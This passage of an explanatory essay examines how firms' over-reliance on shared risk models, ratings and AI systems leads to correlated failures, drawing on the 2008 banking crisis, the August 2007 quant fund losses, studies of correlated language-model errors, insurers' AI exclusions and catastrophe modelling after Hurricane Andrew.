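The table shows what happened to nine large firms. The first seven relied too heavily on models, ratings or assumptions that failed in the crisis. The last two had cut or avoided the most dangerous mortgage investments.

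| Firm | Main mistake or precaution | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Assumed that lenders would keep renewing short-term loans backed by its securities | Absorbed: JPMorgan bought it in March 2008 with the help of a $29 billion Federal Reserve loan |
| Lehman Brothers | Went over its own risk limits and left major property investments out of its stress tests | Closed: bankrupt in September 2008 |
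| Merrill Lynch | Kept large holdings of super-senior slices on the strength of their ratings | Absorbed: Bank of America agreed to buy it in September 2008 |
| Washington Mutual | Made home loans that were safe only while house prices rose | Closed: regulators seized it in September 2008 and sold its business to JPMorgan |
| AIG (insurer) | Insured super-senior slices using a model that ignored the cash it would owe if their prices fell | Rescued: about $170 billion of US government support |
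| Citigroup | Treated about $43 billion of super-senior slices as almost riskless | Rescued: $45 billion of government capital, plus guarantees |
| UBS | Relied on ratings and VaR for about $50 billion of super-senior slices | Rescued: moved up to $39 billion of securities into a Swiss central bank fund |
| Goldman Sachs | Began cutting its mortgage risk in late 2006 | Survived: repaid $10 billion of government capital in 2009 |
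| JPMorgan | Mostly avoided holding CDO slices | Strengthened: bought two failed rivals and repaid $25 billion of government capital |

Better calibration did help. JPMorgan was strong enough to take over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, which is how market selection should work. But it lost more than $6 billion on its own bets in 2012. The magazine CFO reported in late 2007 that Deutsche Bank had come through the mortgage losses far better than Merrill Lynch and UBS, partly because it stood to gain overall if American mortgages lost value.

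Among the firms that relied too much on their models, however, the size of the losses doesn't explain which ones survived. Lehman reported losses of about $6.7 billion in the two quarters before it failed. UBS lost about $18 billion in 2008, according to Risk's report *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*, and Citigroup lost even more. Both were much larger than Lehman, and their governments decided they couldn't let them fail. UBS's assets were worth more than three times Switzerland's annual economic output. In 2008 UBS also raised 34.6 billion Swiss francs of new capital, partly from the Swiss government, according to its annual report for that year.

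How a firm borrowed also mattered greatly. Bear Stearns and Lehman depended on lenders who could refuse to renew their loans overnight. Banks with ordinary customers' deposits had steadier funding, and the Senior Supervisors Group found that such deposits generally held up or grew in late 2007. The group's chairman wrote in a letter introducing its later report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, that the events of 2008 had exposed firms that depended too heavily on uninterrupted funding.

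Northern Rock, a British bank, failed mainly because of how it funded its loans. It had almost no subprime investments, and most of its British borrowers were reliable, but it financed its lending by borrowing in markets that froze in August 2007. Depositors lined up to withdraw their money that September, and the British government took the bank over in February 2008. The bank's assumption that its funding markets would stay open could also be called over-reliance, but its forecasts of whether borrowers would repay weren't the main problem.

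Even the better-prepared firms needed help. In the week after Lehman's bankruptcy, Goldman Sachs also risked losing its lenders, and it became a regulated bank holding company to get permanent access to Federal Reserve loans. It also received about $12.9 billion from AIG, which could pay only because it had been rescued itself. Goldman said it had protected itself against AIG's failure, but that protection was never tested. Without any rescues, competition might have removed some of the best-calibrated firms along with more of the worst.

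A rescued firm also doesn't always end up weaker than its rivals. Credit Suisse lost less than UBS in the crisis and turned down government capital in 2008. In 2023, after years of scandals and losses, it came close to collapse, and UBS took it over.

Smaller American banks, which rarely got rescues of this kind, did close in large numbers. These are the yearly failures recorded by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits:

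| 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 140 | 157 | 92 | 51 | 24 |

No insured bank failed in the last two full years of the boom, when lending standards were falling. Failures peaked in 2010, about three years after the crisis began. From 2008 to 2013, 489 banks failed, or about 6 percent of the roughly 8,500 operating at the end of 2007. Most were small banks that had lent heavily to property developers, and few probably used VaR. Their closure removed some lenders with poor judgment but had little effect on the firms that had relied most on complex risk models.

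### Greenspan's testimony and the reply

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had long believed that banks had so much to lose from bad risk management that they didn't need regulators to prevent it, a view close to the market-selection argument. In October 2008, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people who had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders were "in a state of shocked disbelief." He also blamed the risk models, which he said generally used data from only the previous two decades, a time of euphoria. He said banks would have held much more capital if they had fitted the models to periods of stress.

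Critics replied that governments were to blame, rather than competition. Jorion quotes the economist John Taylor's view that government actions "caused, prolonged, and worsened" the crisis. Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had encouraged the housing boom by keeping interest rates too low, and that the unpredictable rescues of 2008 had deepened the panic. Other critics argued that if lenders expect the government to repay them when a large bank fails, they have little reason to charge a reckless bank more or refuse it a loan. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the largest banks had a higher risk of extreme losses, and suggested that these banks took more risk because they expected a bailout.

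Regulation also made it cheaper to rely too heavily on models and ratings. Because super-senior slices had AAA ratings and added little to VaR, UBS needed little capital to hold them. A bank that doubted the ratings and set aside more capital than the rules required would have had less money to use elsewhere than its competitors.

These are good reasons to doubt that 2008 was a test of unhindered competition, but they explain the lenders' behavior better than the managers'. Shareholders in Lehman and Washington Mutual lost nearly everything, and Bear Stearns's shareholders received $10 for shares that had traded above $170 in early 2007. Senior managers at these firms owned large amounts of stock and lost fortunes. The Swiss commission found people at UBS who sincerely believed their positions were safe. People who believed that had no reason to count on a rescue. The promise of rescue may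 still have played a part there by helping the bank borrow cheaply enough to make the thin profits on super-senior slices worthwhile.

The capital rules didn't force anyone to buy the slices, either. The 11 firms that the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed worked under broadly similar rules, and some could presumably have expected the same government help. But some firms examined the loans for themselves and cut their holdings while there were still buyers.

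## When many firms rely on the same model

JPMorgan could buy two failing rivals in 2008 because it hadn't made the same mistakes. Competition can replace poor judgment with better judgment only if firms differ in this way. If every firm acts on the same forecast, they all do well or badly together, and customers have no better firm to turn to. Many firms can then fail at once from the same cause, which is called correlated failure.

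### Ten firms and one model

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of going out of business because its model misled it. If the failures are independent, one firm fails in an average year. The other nine take over its customers and can find out what it did wrong.

Now suppose all ten firms buy the same model and rely on it in the same way. Each firm still has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and the average is still one failure a year. But in nine years out of ten no firm fails, and in the remaining year they all do. Competition doesn't favor any firm in the years without failures, and no firm is left to take over when all ten fail. The table includes a mixed case, in which eight firms share a model and two have their own.

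| | All separate | Eight share, two separate | All share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 35% | 73% | 90% |
| Chance that at least eight fail | 1 in 2.7 million | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 10% |

Having two separate firms makes the whole industry a hundred times less likely to disappear in a given year. But those two would have to serve the customers of all ten firms, and they might not last long enough to do so. If no new firms replace them when they fail, there is about a 35 percent chance that both will be gone by the end of the year in which the other eight collapse.

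The separate firms also tend to look worse in the meantime. The shared model has a 59 percent chance of getting through the first five years without trouble. If it does, none of its eight users will have failed, but there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the two separate firms will have. An investor would probably conclude that the shared model was safer, although every firm faced the same risk.

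### Shared and individual risks in evolution

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo give a similar example in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*. Animals can nest in a valley or on a plateau. When it is sunny, which is 75 percent of the time, only the valley nests succeed. When it rains, the valley floods and only the plateau nests succeed. An animal gives its own young the best chance by always choosing the valley. But if every animal does that, the population dies out the first time it rains. The population that grows fastest puts three quarters of its nests in the valley and one quarter on the plateau.

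For example, if a successful nest produces three young and each generation has only one kind of weather, the mixed population multiplies by 2.25 in a sunny generation and by 0.75 in a rainy one. After three sunny generations and one rainy one, the mixed population is about 8.5 times its original size, and the valley population is extinct.

If each valley nest has its own 25 percent chance of flooding, the ranking reverses. About a quarter of the valley nests flood in every generation, so a large valley population multiplies by about 2.25 each time. After four generations it is about 26 times as large, compared with about 12 times for a mixed population. Nesting only in the valley is therefore the best strategy when nests flood independently, though it is fatal when they all flood together. The mixed strategy follows the same arithmetic as Nora's bets, which she split in proportion to the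 chance of rain.

Unlike animals, firms have managers who choose which risks to take, and no manager wants to accept worse odds for the good of the industry. The one private reward for being different is that a firm that survives when its rivals fail can take over their business. Several forces weaken or outweigh that reward.

### Why firms end up with the same model

Managers may copy each other to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, some managers are skilled and others aren't, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Skilled managers tend to get the same information because it reflects something real, while unskilled managers get only noise. Agreeing with others therefore makes a manager look skilled, so a manager may ignore private doubts and copy an earlier manager's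 decision.

Suppose half of all managers are skilled and see the same forecast, which is right 80 percent of the time. The other half guess and are right 50 percent of the time. An employer who compares two managers' decisions would estimate the chance that one of them is skilled as follows.

| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This manager was right | 65% | 53% |
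| This manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

When a manager makes the same mistake as other managers, the employer's estimate of that manager's competence falls only from 50 to 46 percent, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. So a risk manager who doubts the industry's usual model may keep using it anyway, especially if the job depends more on reputation than on the firm's long-run profit.

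Firms can also converge without copying each other, because they buy from the same suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, European Central Bank researchers warn that banks and asset managers increasingly depend on a few AI providers, which could expose them to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks. Buying from several suppliers may not solve this. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen and the insurer Zurich found that AI systems that look independent often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

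Regulators can add to the pressure on firms to use the same model, since a standard method is easier to check and compare. Before 2008, capital rules let banks hold less capital against AAA-rated securities, so the rating agencies' mistake affected many banks at the same time.

### When it pays to fail together

A government can usually let a single bank fail, because healthy rivals can buy it. If most banks fail at once, few buyers are left, and the government may decide that a rescue costs less than letting lending stop. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that banks that expect such a rescue have a reason to make similar loans.

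Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If one fails alone, its owners get nothing and the other bank gains $40 million by buying it cheaply. If both fail, the government steps in and each bank's owners keep $50 million. If the banks use separate models and fail independently, each has a 9 percent chance of buying its rival and a 1 percent chance of a joint rescue, worth $4.1 million on average. If they use the same model and always fail together, each has a 10 percent chance of a joint rescue, worth $5 million on average. The banks therefore do better with the same model, but only because they expect to be rescued. Without rescues, separate models would be worth $3.6 million and the shared model nothing.

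Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this incentive is stronger for small banks, because a large bank may expect help even if it fails alone. But small banks would often have been wrong to count on help, since many were closed after 2008.

Help can also come as low interest rates for everyone. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole model a central bank that cuts rates when many banks run short of cash. The cut is most helpful to banks that borrowed recklessly, while a careful bank has given up profit for protection it didn't need. Each bank's best choice then depends on what the others do, so the whole industry can end up either careful or reckless.

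Both theories explain why banks might choose to fail together, but there is little direct evidence that managers reason this way. Reputation and common suppliers could have produced the same crowding without anyone expecting a rescue.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Firms that build their own models can still share a risk if those models lead them to the same investments. In 2007, many hedge funds used formulas to buy shares that looked likely to do well and bet against shares that looked likely to do badly. In the week of August 6, several of them suddenly lost heavily. CFO reported that prominent funds run by Goldman Sachs and Renaissance Technologies, among others, had lost from 5 percent to more than 30 percent. Hedge funds of all kinds lost only about 1.4 percent on average that month.

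Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had quickly closed its positions, perhaps because its lenders demanded more money. As it sold the shares that the formulas ranked highly and bought back the ones it had bet against, prices moved against every fund with a similar portfolio.

Borrowing spread the damage. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $600 million of investments, the most its lenders allow. If prices move 3 percent against it, it loses $18 million, and its remaining $82 million supports only $492 million of investments. It has to sell about $90 million of them, which pushes prices further against the other funds that still hold them.

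Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated typical strategies using market data. In the 2011 version of their paper, they dated a small wave of selling to August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Starting on August 8, some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew their money, which made it harder to sell without moving prices.

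Prices rebounded sharply on Friday, August 10. Funds that still held their positions recovered much of their losses, but those that had sold the day before missed the rebound. Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion into one of Goldman's struggling funds. Renaissance's Medallion fund, owned mostly by Renaissance employees, recovered and ended the year with a large gain.

The formulas had not become bad at picking shares. Khandani and Lo found that a simulated strategy of very rapid share trading lost money that week but was profitable before and after it. The funds had instead relied on their models too much when they borrowed as if only their own trades mattered. Which funds survived depended largely on whether they could hold their positions until Friday, so the week was a poor test of whose forecasts were best.

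### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even without a crisis. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

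Suppose there are three applicants, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. In one version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, rankings that put more pairs of applicants in the wrong order are less likely. Suppose each firm's staff rank the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

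| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each ends up with $61,800 instead of the $62,100 it would get if both used their own staff. They get less because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, and if the algorithm has underrated someone, neither firm is likely to notice. With separate lists, the second firm would have a new assessment of the candidates.

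Competition can't correct this, because a firm that went back to its own staff would drop to $61,400 and fall behind its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the harm may be hard to notice, since no shock draws attention to it.

The loss in the example is only about half a percent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4 percent, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, both firms gain from using it. The result also depends on what kinds of mistakes the rankings contain. Under one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in a simulation with 15 applicants, a firm sometimes did better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a similar hiring market, puts an upper limit on the loss and concludes that sharing doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

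### How often language models make the same mistake

Firms that buy different AI systems may still get the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and compared this with the rate expected if each picked a wrong answer at random.

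| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair from separate companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on almost every question that both got wrong.

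Picking at random is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't allow for this. But the reason errors match matters less when a firm uses one model to check another. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of cases, and the firm accepts an answer when they agree. If their errors were independent and there were three equally likely wrong answers, the firm would accept a wrong answer in about 0.3 percent of cases. If the checker is wrong on half the cases the other model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those shared errors, the figure is 3 percent, nine times as high.

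Earlier and later studies have found similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

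Even if models make the same errors on a test, the firms using them won't necessarily fail together. Most wrong answers cost little, and firms use the models for different work with different amounts of checking. The danger is greatest when many firms use a model for the same task and a single mistake is expensive, as it was for banks with mortgage securities.

### The case for sharing a good model

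Diversity can reduce accuracy if it means using worse models. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real résumés. Firms hired the strongest applicants most reliably when each used one of the latest models, even though the errors of those models were more alike than the errors of models picked at random. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. The results for applicants were mixed. When 20 firms with randomly chosen models each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere,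 compared with well under 1 percent if the firms had chosen independently. But in a simulation where firms competed to fill jobs, applicants were more likely to end up at a firm they preferred if every firm used the same model, because those who got offers had more to choose from.

Suppose a model shared by the ten firms has a 2 percent chance each year of ruining all of them, while separate models would each have a 10 percent chance of ruining their own firm. On average, 0.2 firms fail each year with the shared model and one fails with separate models. Each firm is therefore safer with the shared model. Everyone else is worse off with it only if losing all ten firms at once does more than five times as much damage as losing ten firms one at a time.

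That condition seems unlikely for hairdressers but quite plausible for banks or power companies. Nobody can estimate the 2 percent from experience, though, if the shared failure has never happened. A firm may be right to prefer the best available model without knowing how exposed its industry has become.

### Insurers and simultaneous claims

Insurers care whether losses arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 companies depend on one AI model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it might not survive the year it owes $1 billion.

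In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that three insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that one exclusion WR Berkley proposed would cover "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by November 2026, though not all of them were using them. Many filings use standard wording from ISO, an organization that drafts policy terms for the industry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, which together exclude injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when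 these arise from generative AI.

People in the industry have given several reasons, including fear of simultaneous claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI supplier's error that caused a thousand losses at once. The insurer Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could affect many customers at the same time. Chubb also warned in a guide for risk managers that AI losses may become more correlated. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, made a similar point about reliance on a few AI and cloud companies in *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026).

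Other explanations have more to do with uncertainty. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called language models "a black box". Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said that insurers had not yet accounted for AI liability in their terms (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). So far insurers are reacting mostly to losses they expect. In October 2026, the head of the broker Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date" and said the industry still needed to understand how AI risks add up (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

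When many firms rely on the same model, competition is bad at weeding out those that trust it too much, but insurance could help. Greenberg expects insurers to sell separate AI cover and to charge according to each customer's risk, so careless firms would pay more even before anything went wrong. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that a few companies already sell such policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million. A firm without cover bears its own losses, which gives it more reason to check its AI systems but also makes a large loss more likely to bankrupt it.

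## When the failure is rare and ruinous

A firm that a single event could bankrupt may look healthy until that event happens. Competition acts on profits and losses that firms have already made, so it can't penalize a danger that hasn't yet cost anyone money. If the danger strikes only once in several decades, firms that ignore it may outgrow their careful rivals for a manager's entire career.

### Growth with a small chance of ruin

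In a hypothetical industry, two groups of firms start out the same size. The cautious firms grow 5 percent a year. The others rely too heavily on a model, so they keep thinner reserves and invest more of their money. They grow 8 percent a year, but each has a 4 percent yearly chance of ruin, a loss large enough to end the firm whatever its past earnings. After ten years, 66 percent of the over-reliant firms survive, and each survivor is 1.33 times the size of a cautious firm.

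If ruin strikes firms independently, a large over-reliant group loses about 4 percent of its members every year. The group grows only 3.7 percent a year and after ten years has fallen to 0.88 of its rivals' size, so competition is working, but slowly. If one event ruins all the over-reliant firms together, there is a two-in-three chance that none has failed after ten years, in which case the group is a third larger than its rivals, and a one-in-three chance that all of them have failed.

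The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance of ruin.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Over-reliant group's size after ten years, if firms fail independently (cautious group = 1) | Chance of no disaster in ten years, if all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 90% |
| 2% | 1.08 | 82% |
| 4% | 0.88 | 66% |
| 8% | 0.58 | 43% |

When 2 percent of over-reliant firms fail each year, the group still grows faster than its rivals. Competition favors over-reliance at any failure rate below a threshold of just under 2.8 percent. At 2 percent, an individual firm has only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century, and by the log-growth measure used to compare Nora and Paul, any chance of total loss outweighs every gain. But the mix of firms in an industry depends on how fast the survivors have grown, not on how long each firm can expect to last.

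Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that a practice is safe. Suppose an investor thinks the yearly chance of a shared disaster is equally likely to be 4 percent or 1 percent. After ten years without one, the investor should still give the higher figure a 42 percent probability, and after twenty years 35 percent. If 100 firms faced these risks independently, there would be an average of four failures a year or one, and the investor could tell which within two or three years.

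### Limited liability

Most companies have limited liability, so their owners can lose only the money they put in. Any further loss falls on customers, lenders or taxpayers. A rare disaster therefore costs the owners less than it costs society as a whole.

A hypothetical insurer covers homes along one stretch of coast, and its owners have put in $20 million. Each year has a 2 percent chance of a storm that causes $200 million in claims, so claims average $4 million a year. The insurer's model puts the chance at 1.5 percent, so it charges $3 million a year. If the owners had to pay every claim, they would lose an average of $1 million a year. With limited liability, they gain $3 million in a year without the storm and lose their $20 million in a year with it, for an average gain of about $2.5 million a year. When the storm comes, the insurer can pay $23 million, and its customers are still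 owed $177 million.

The owners have little reason to correct the model. With an accurate model, they would charge $4 million and lose customers to any insurer that still charged $3 million. Owners who knew the true risk might therefore behave like owners who trusted the model, which makes over-reliance hard to tell apart from a calculated gamble. Rules that require owners to risk more of their own money make this gamble less attractive. In this example, the business stops being worthwhile for the owners once they have about $147 million at stake.

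### Why cautious managers can lose their clients first

Managers who invest other people's money also risk losing their clients. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied this risk among arbitrageurs, specialists who buy an asset when they think it is too cheap and wait for the price to recover. Their clients don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it, so they go by past returns. If the price falls further, some clients react to the loss by withdrawing their money, even though the asset now offers a larger gain.

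In one of Shleifer and Vishny's numerical examples, an asset is certain to be worth $1 in the end. The arbitrageurs invest everything at 90 cents. The price then drops 15 percent, to about 76 cents, and after withdrawals the arbitrageurs' funds are down 18 percent. They have to sell some of their holdings just as the gain from waiting has risen from 11 percent to 31 percent.

The clients are being reasonable, because a loss can come from bad luck or bad judgment and they can't easily tell which. A good manager might try to reassure them by offering to cover their losses, but Shleifer and Vishny explain that limited liability undermines such offers. It caps the penalty for failure, so less able managers can make the same offer and hope to get lucky.

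Shleifer and Vishny didn't model managers who stay out of a dangerous business, but such managers face a similar problem. In the growth example, $100 in an over-reliant firm becomes $147 after five years if no disaster strikes, while $100 in a cautious firm becomes $128. The chance of avoiding a shared disaster for those five years is 82 percent, so most clients who compare five-year records will prefer the over-reliant firm. If they moved 5 percent of the cautious firm's money elsewhere each year, the cautious firm would stop growing.

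Contracts that prevent clients from withdrawing would protect a cautious manager, but according to Shleifer and Vishny, such contracts are uncommon because they would also trap clients with a bad one. Established funds can keep their clients through a bad period better than new ones, so the managers with the best chance of being proved right may be those who already have a good record.

### What insurers believed before Hurricane Andrew

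Property insurance is probably the best case for the view that a catastrophe can correct misplaced trust. Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida on August 24, 1992, and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, had cost them about $4 billion, and no disaster anywhere before Hugo had cost them more than $1 billion.

Before Andrew, most insurers estimated their possible hurricane losses from past claims, a simple predictive model whose data came from a quiet period. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modeling company AIR Worldwide, describe how insurers had once marked the properties they covered with pins on a map to avoid having too many in one place. The maps let insurers limit their exposure without a forecast. Insurers mostly gave them up in the 1960s and 1970s because they took a lot of time and there had been no major losses. Meanwhile,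 the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75 percent between 1970 and 1990.

A better model already existed. Karen Clark had founded Applied Insurance Research (later AIR) in 1987 to sell what is now called a catastrophe model, which simulated many possible hurricanes and estimated what each would cost. Clark told Business Insurance that before Andrew people thought the worst possible hurricane would cost about $7 billion, while her first model produced estimates of up to $60 billion. The company had about 30 clients when Andrew struck, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), but Clark recalled that even companies using the model "really didn't believe the numbers." Insurers relied too heavily on past claims and made too little use of a model that would have shown them the danger.

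Within hours of the storm's arrival, AIR faxed its clients a loss estimate of up to $13 billion. Reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012). The scale of the loss took about nine months to become clear, according to Insurance & Technology.

Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew shouldn't have surprised anyone. Its winds were nearly identical to Hugo's, but it hit a county with more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. Florida had seen relatively few hurricanes in the previous 20 years or so. That record should have lowered a careful insurer's estimate of the risk only a little, but many insurers had treated it as an upper limit on the risk.

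### How the industry changed after the storm

Churney and Ma count 11 insurers that Hurricane Andrew helped bankrupt and about 30 more that lost much of their capital. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, counts at least 16 failures in 1992 and 1993, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026).

The largest insurers survived because their parent companies rescued them. *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, part of a report by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), describes how State Farm's home-insurance company lost $4 billion and nearly became insolvent. Allstate paid out $1.9 billion, $500 million more than its total profit from 53 years of business in Florida.

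So bankruptcies removed some insurers that had misjudged the risk, but they can't explain why the rest of the industry changed. AIR had so few clients, and those clients trusted its figures so little, that there was hardly a group of well-calibrated insurers ready to take over. Part of the change came from new reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, which investors set up in Bermuda. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) credits them with leading the move from rules of thumb to catastrophe models.

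Most of the other changes were adaptations to outside pressure. Churney and Ma describe how rating agencies, policymakers and company boards began to require insurers to report their estimated catastrophe losses and show that they had enough capital to pay them. Florida set up a commission to review hurricane models. Moody's, which now owns the modeling company RMS, reports that the commission has certified RMS's model continuously since 1997.

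Bermuda now has a capital rule of this kind. According to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), large commercial property insurers there must hold enough capital to cover their average loss in the worst 1 percent of years. Unlike the value at risk that banks used before 2008, this measure reflects how bad the worst losses are. In 2024 a loss of that size, after reinsurance, would have used up about 30 percent of the average insurer's capital.

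The changes seem to have helped. Churney and Ma report that after the record-breaking hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, only three very small Florida insurers became insolvent, none of them because of Hurricane Katrina. But Churney and Ma had an interest in showing that catastrophe models worked, and the models can't be the whole explanation, because insurers had also raised their prices and left some risky areas.

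Customers and surviving insurers paid for some of the mistakes. The insurers that Andrew bankrupted left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). In the United States, state guaranty funds pay such claims and charge the cost to the remaining insurers in the state. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that these charges lead sound insurers to cut back their business in states where others have failed, partly to reduce their share of the bill. A guaranty fund can therefore discourage better firms from expanding when worse ones fail.

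### A few catastrophe models for the whole industry

The new models replaced many separate misjudgments with a few shared ones. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, cite surveys by the Bermuda regulator in which the share of insurers using a single outside model rose from 39 percent in 2011 to 59 percent in 2017. The share was 87 percent in the regulator's 2024 survey, but it has fluctuated a good deal and was 70 percent a year earlier. Every insurer that named an outside model in 2024 used AIR, RMS or both. The regulator warns that if these models underestimate losses, the whole industry's capital could suffer.

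Heinrich and colleagues used a computer simulation to estimate how much this matters. In it, insurers sell cover against disasters, pay dividends, buy reinsurance and go bankrupt if they can't pay their claims. They use one to four risk models to choose which risks to accept. Each model underestimates some kinds of disaster and overestimates others, and the errors differ between models. If all the insurers share one model, they all take on too much of the same underpriced risk.

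In a simulation described by the Oxford Mathematical Institute, about 20 percent more insurers survived with four models instead of one, and the number of uninsured risks halved. Reinsurance reduced but didn't eliminate the harm from a shared model. However, the simulation assumes that the four models make different mistakes. Real modeling companies study the same storms and read the same research, so adding another model might help less in practice.

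Regulation may be one reason insurers use so few models. Cundy, in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, quotes Dickie Whitaker, who runs an open-source modeling project, as saying European insurance rules made it costly to get several models approved. The European insurance regulator rejected that criticism but said it was looking into wider use of open-source models.

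Insurers adjust the models' results. In Bermuda, the average margin they add to a model's estimate of a very bad year rose from 6.6 percent in 2020 to 11.9 percent in 2024. The regulator links the increase to rising claims costs and to hazards that the commercial models may not fully capture. About 41 percent of the insurers there also had their own models.

### Florida's insurers after Hurricane Irma

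Recent storms in Florida have exposed a shared weakness among insurers, though not quite the one that Heinrich and colleagues simulated. *The Florida property insurance market ran aground. Can the ship be righted?* (2023), by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, reports that ten insurers had gone into liquidation by early 2023. Together they had 16.4 percent of the Florida market when Hurricane Irma struck in 2017, and most of them failed in 2021 or later.

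Irma shouldn't have been severe enough to do this. Demotech, the main rating agency for Florida property insurers, required them to have enough reinsurance for a hurricane expected once in 130 years. By one estimate, a storm like Irma should be expected every 15 to 20 years. But Florida law made it cheap and profitable to sue insurers, and contractors and lawyers reopened old claims and filed new ones years after the storm. At the four insurers whose records Milliman examined, the estimated final cost of Irma at least doubled between mid-2018 and 2022, and at one it nearly quadrupled.

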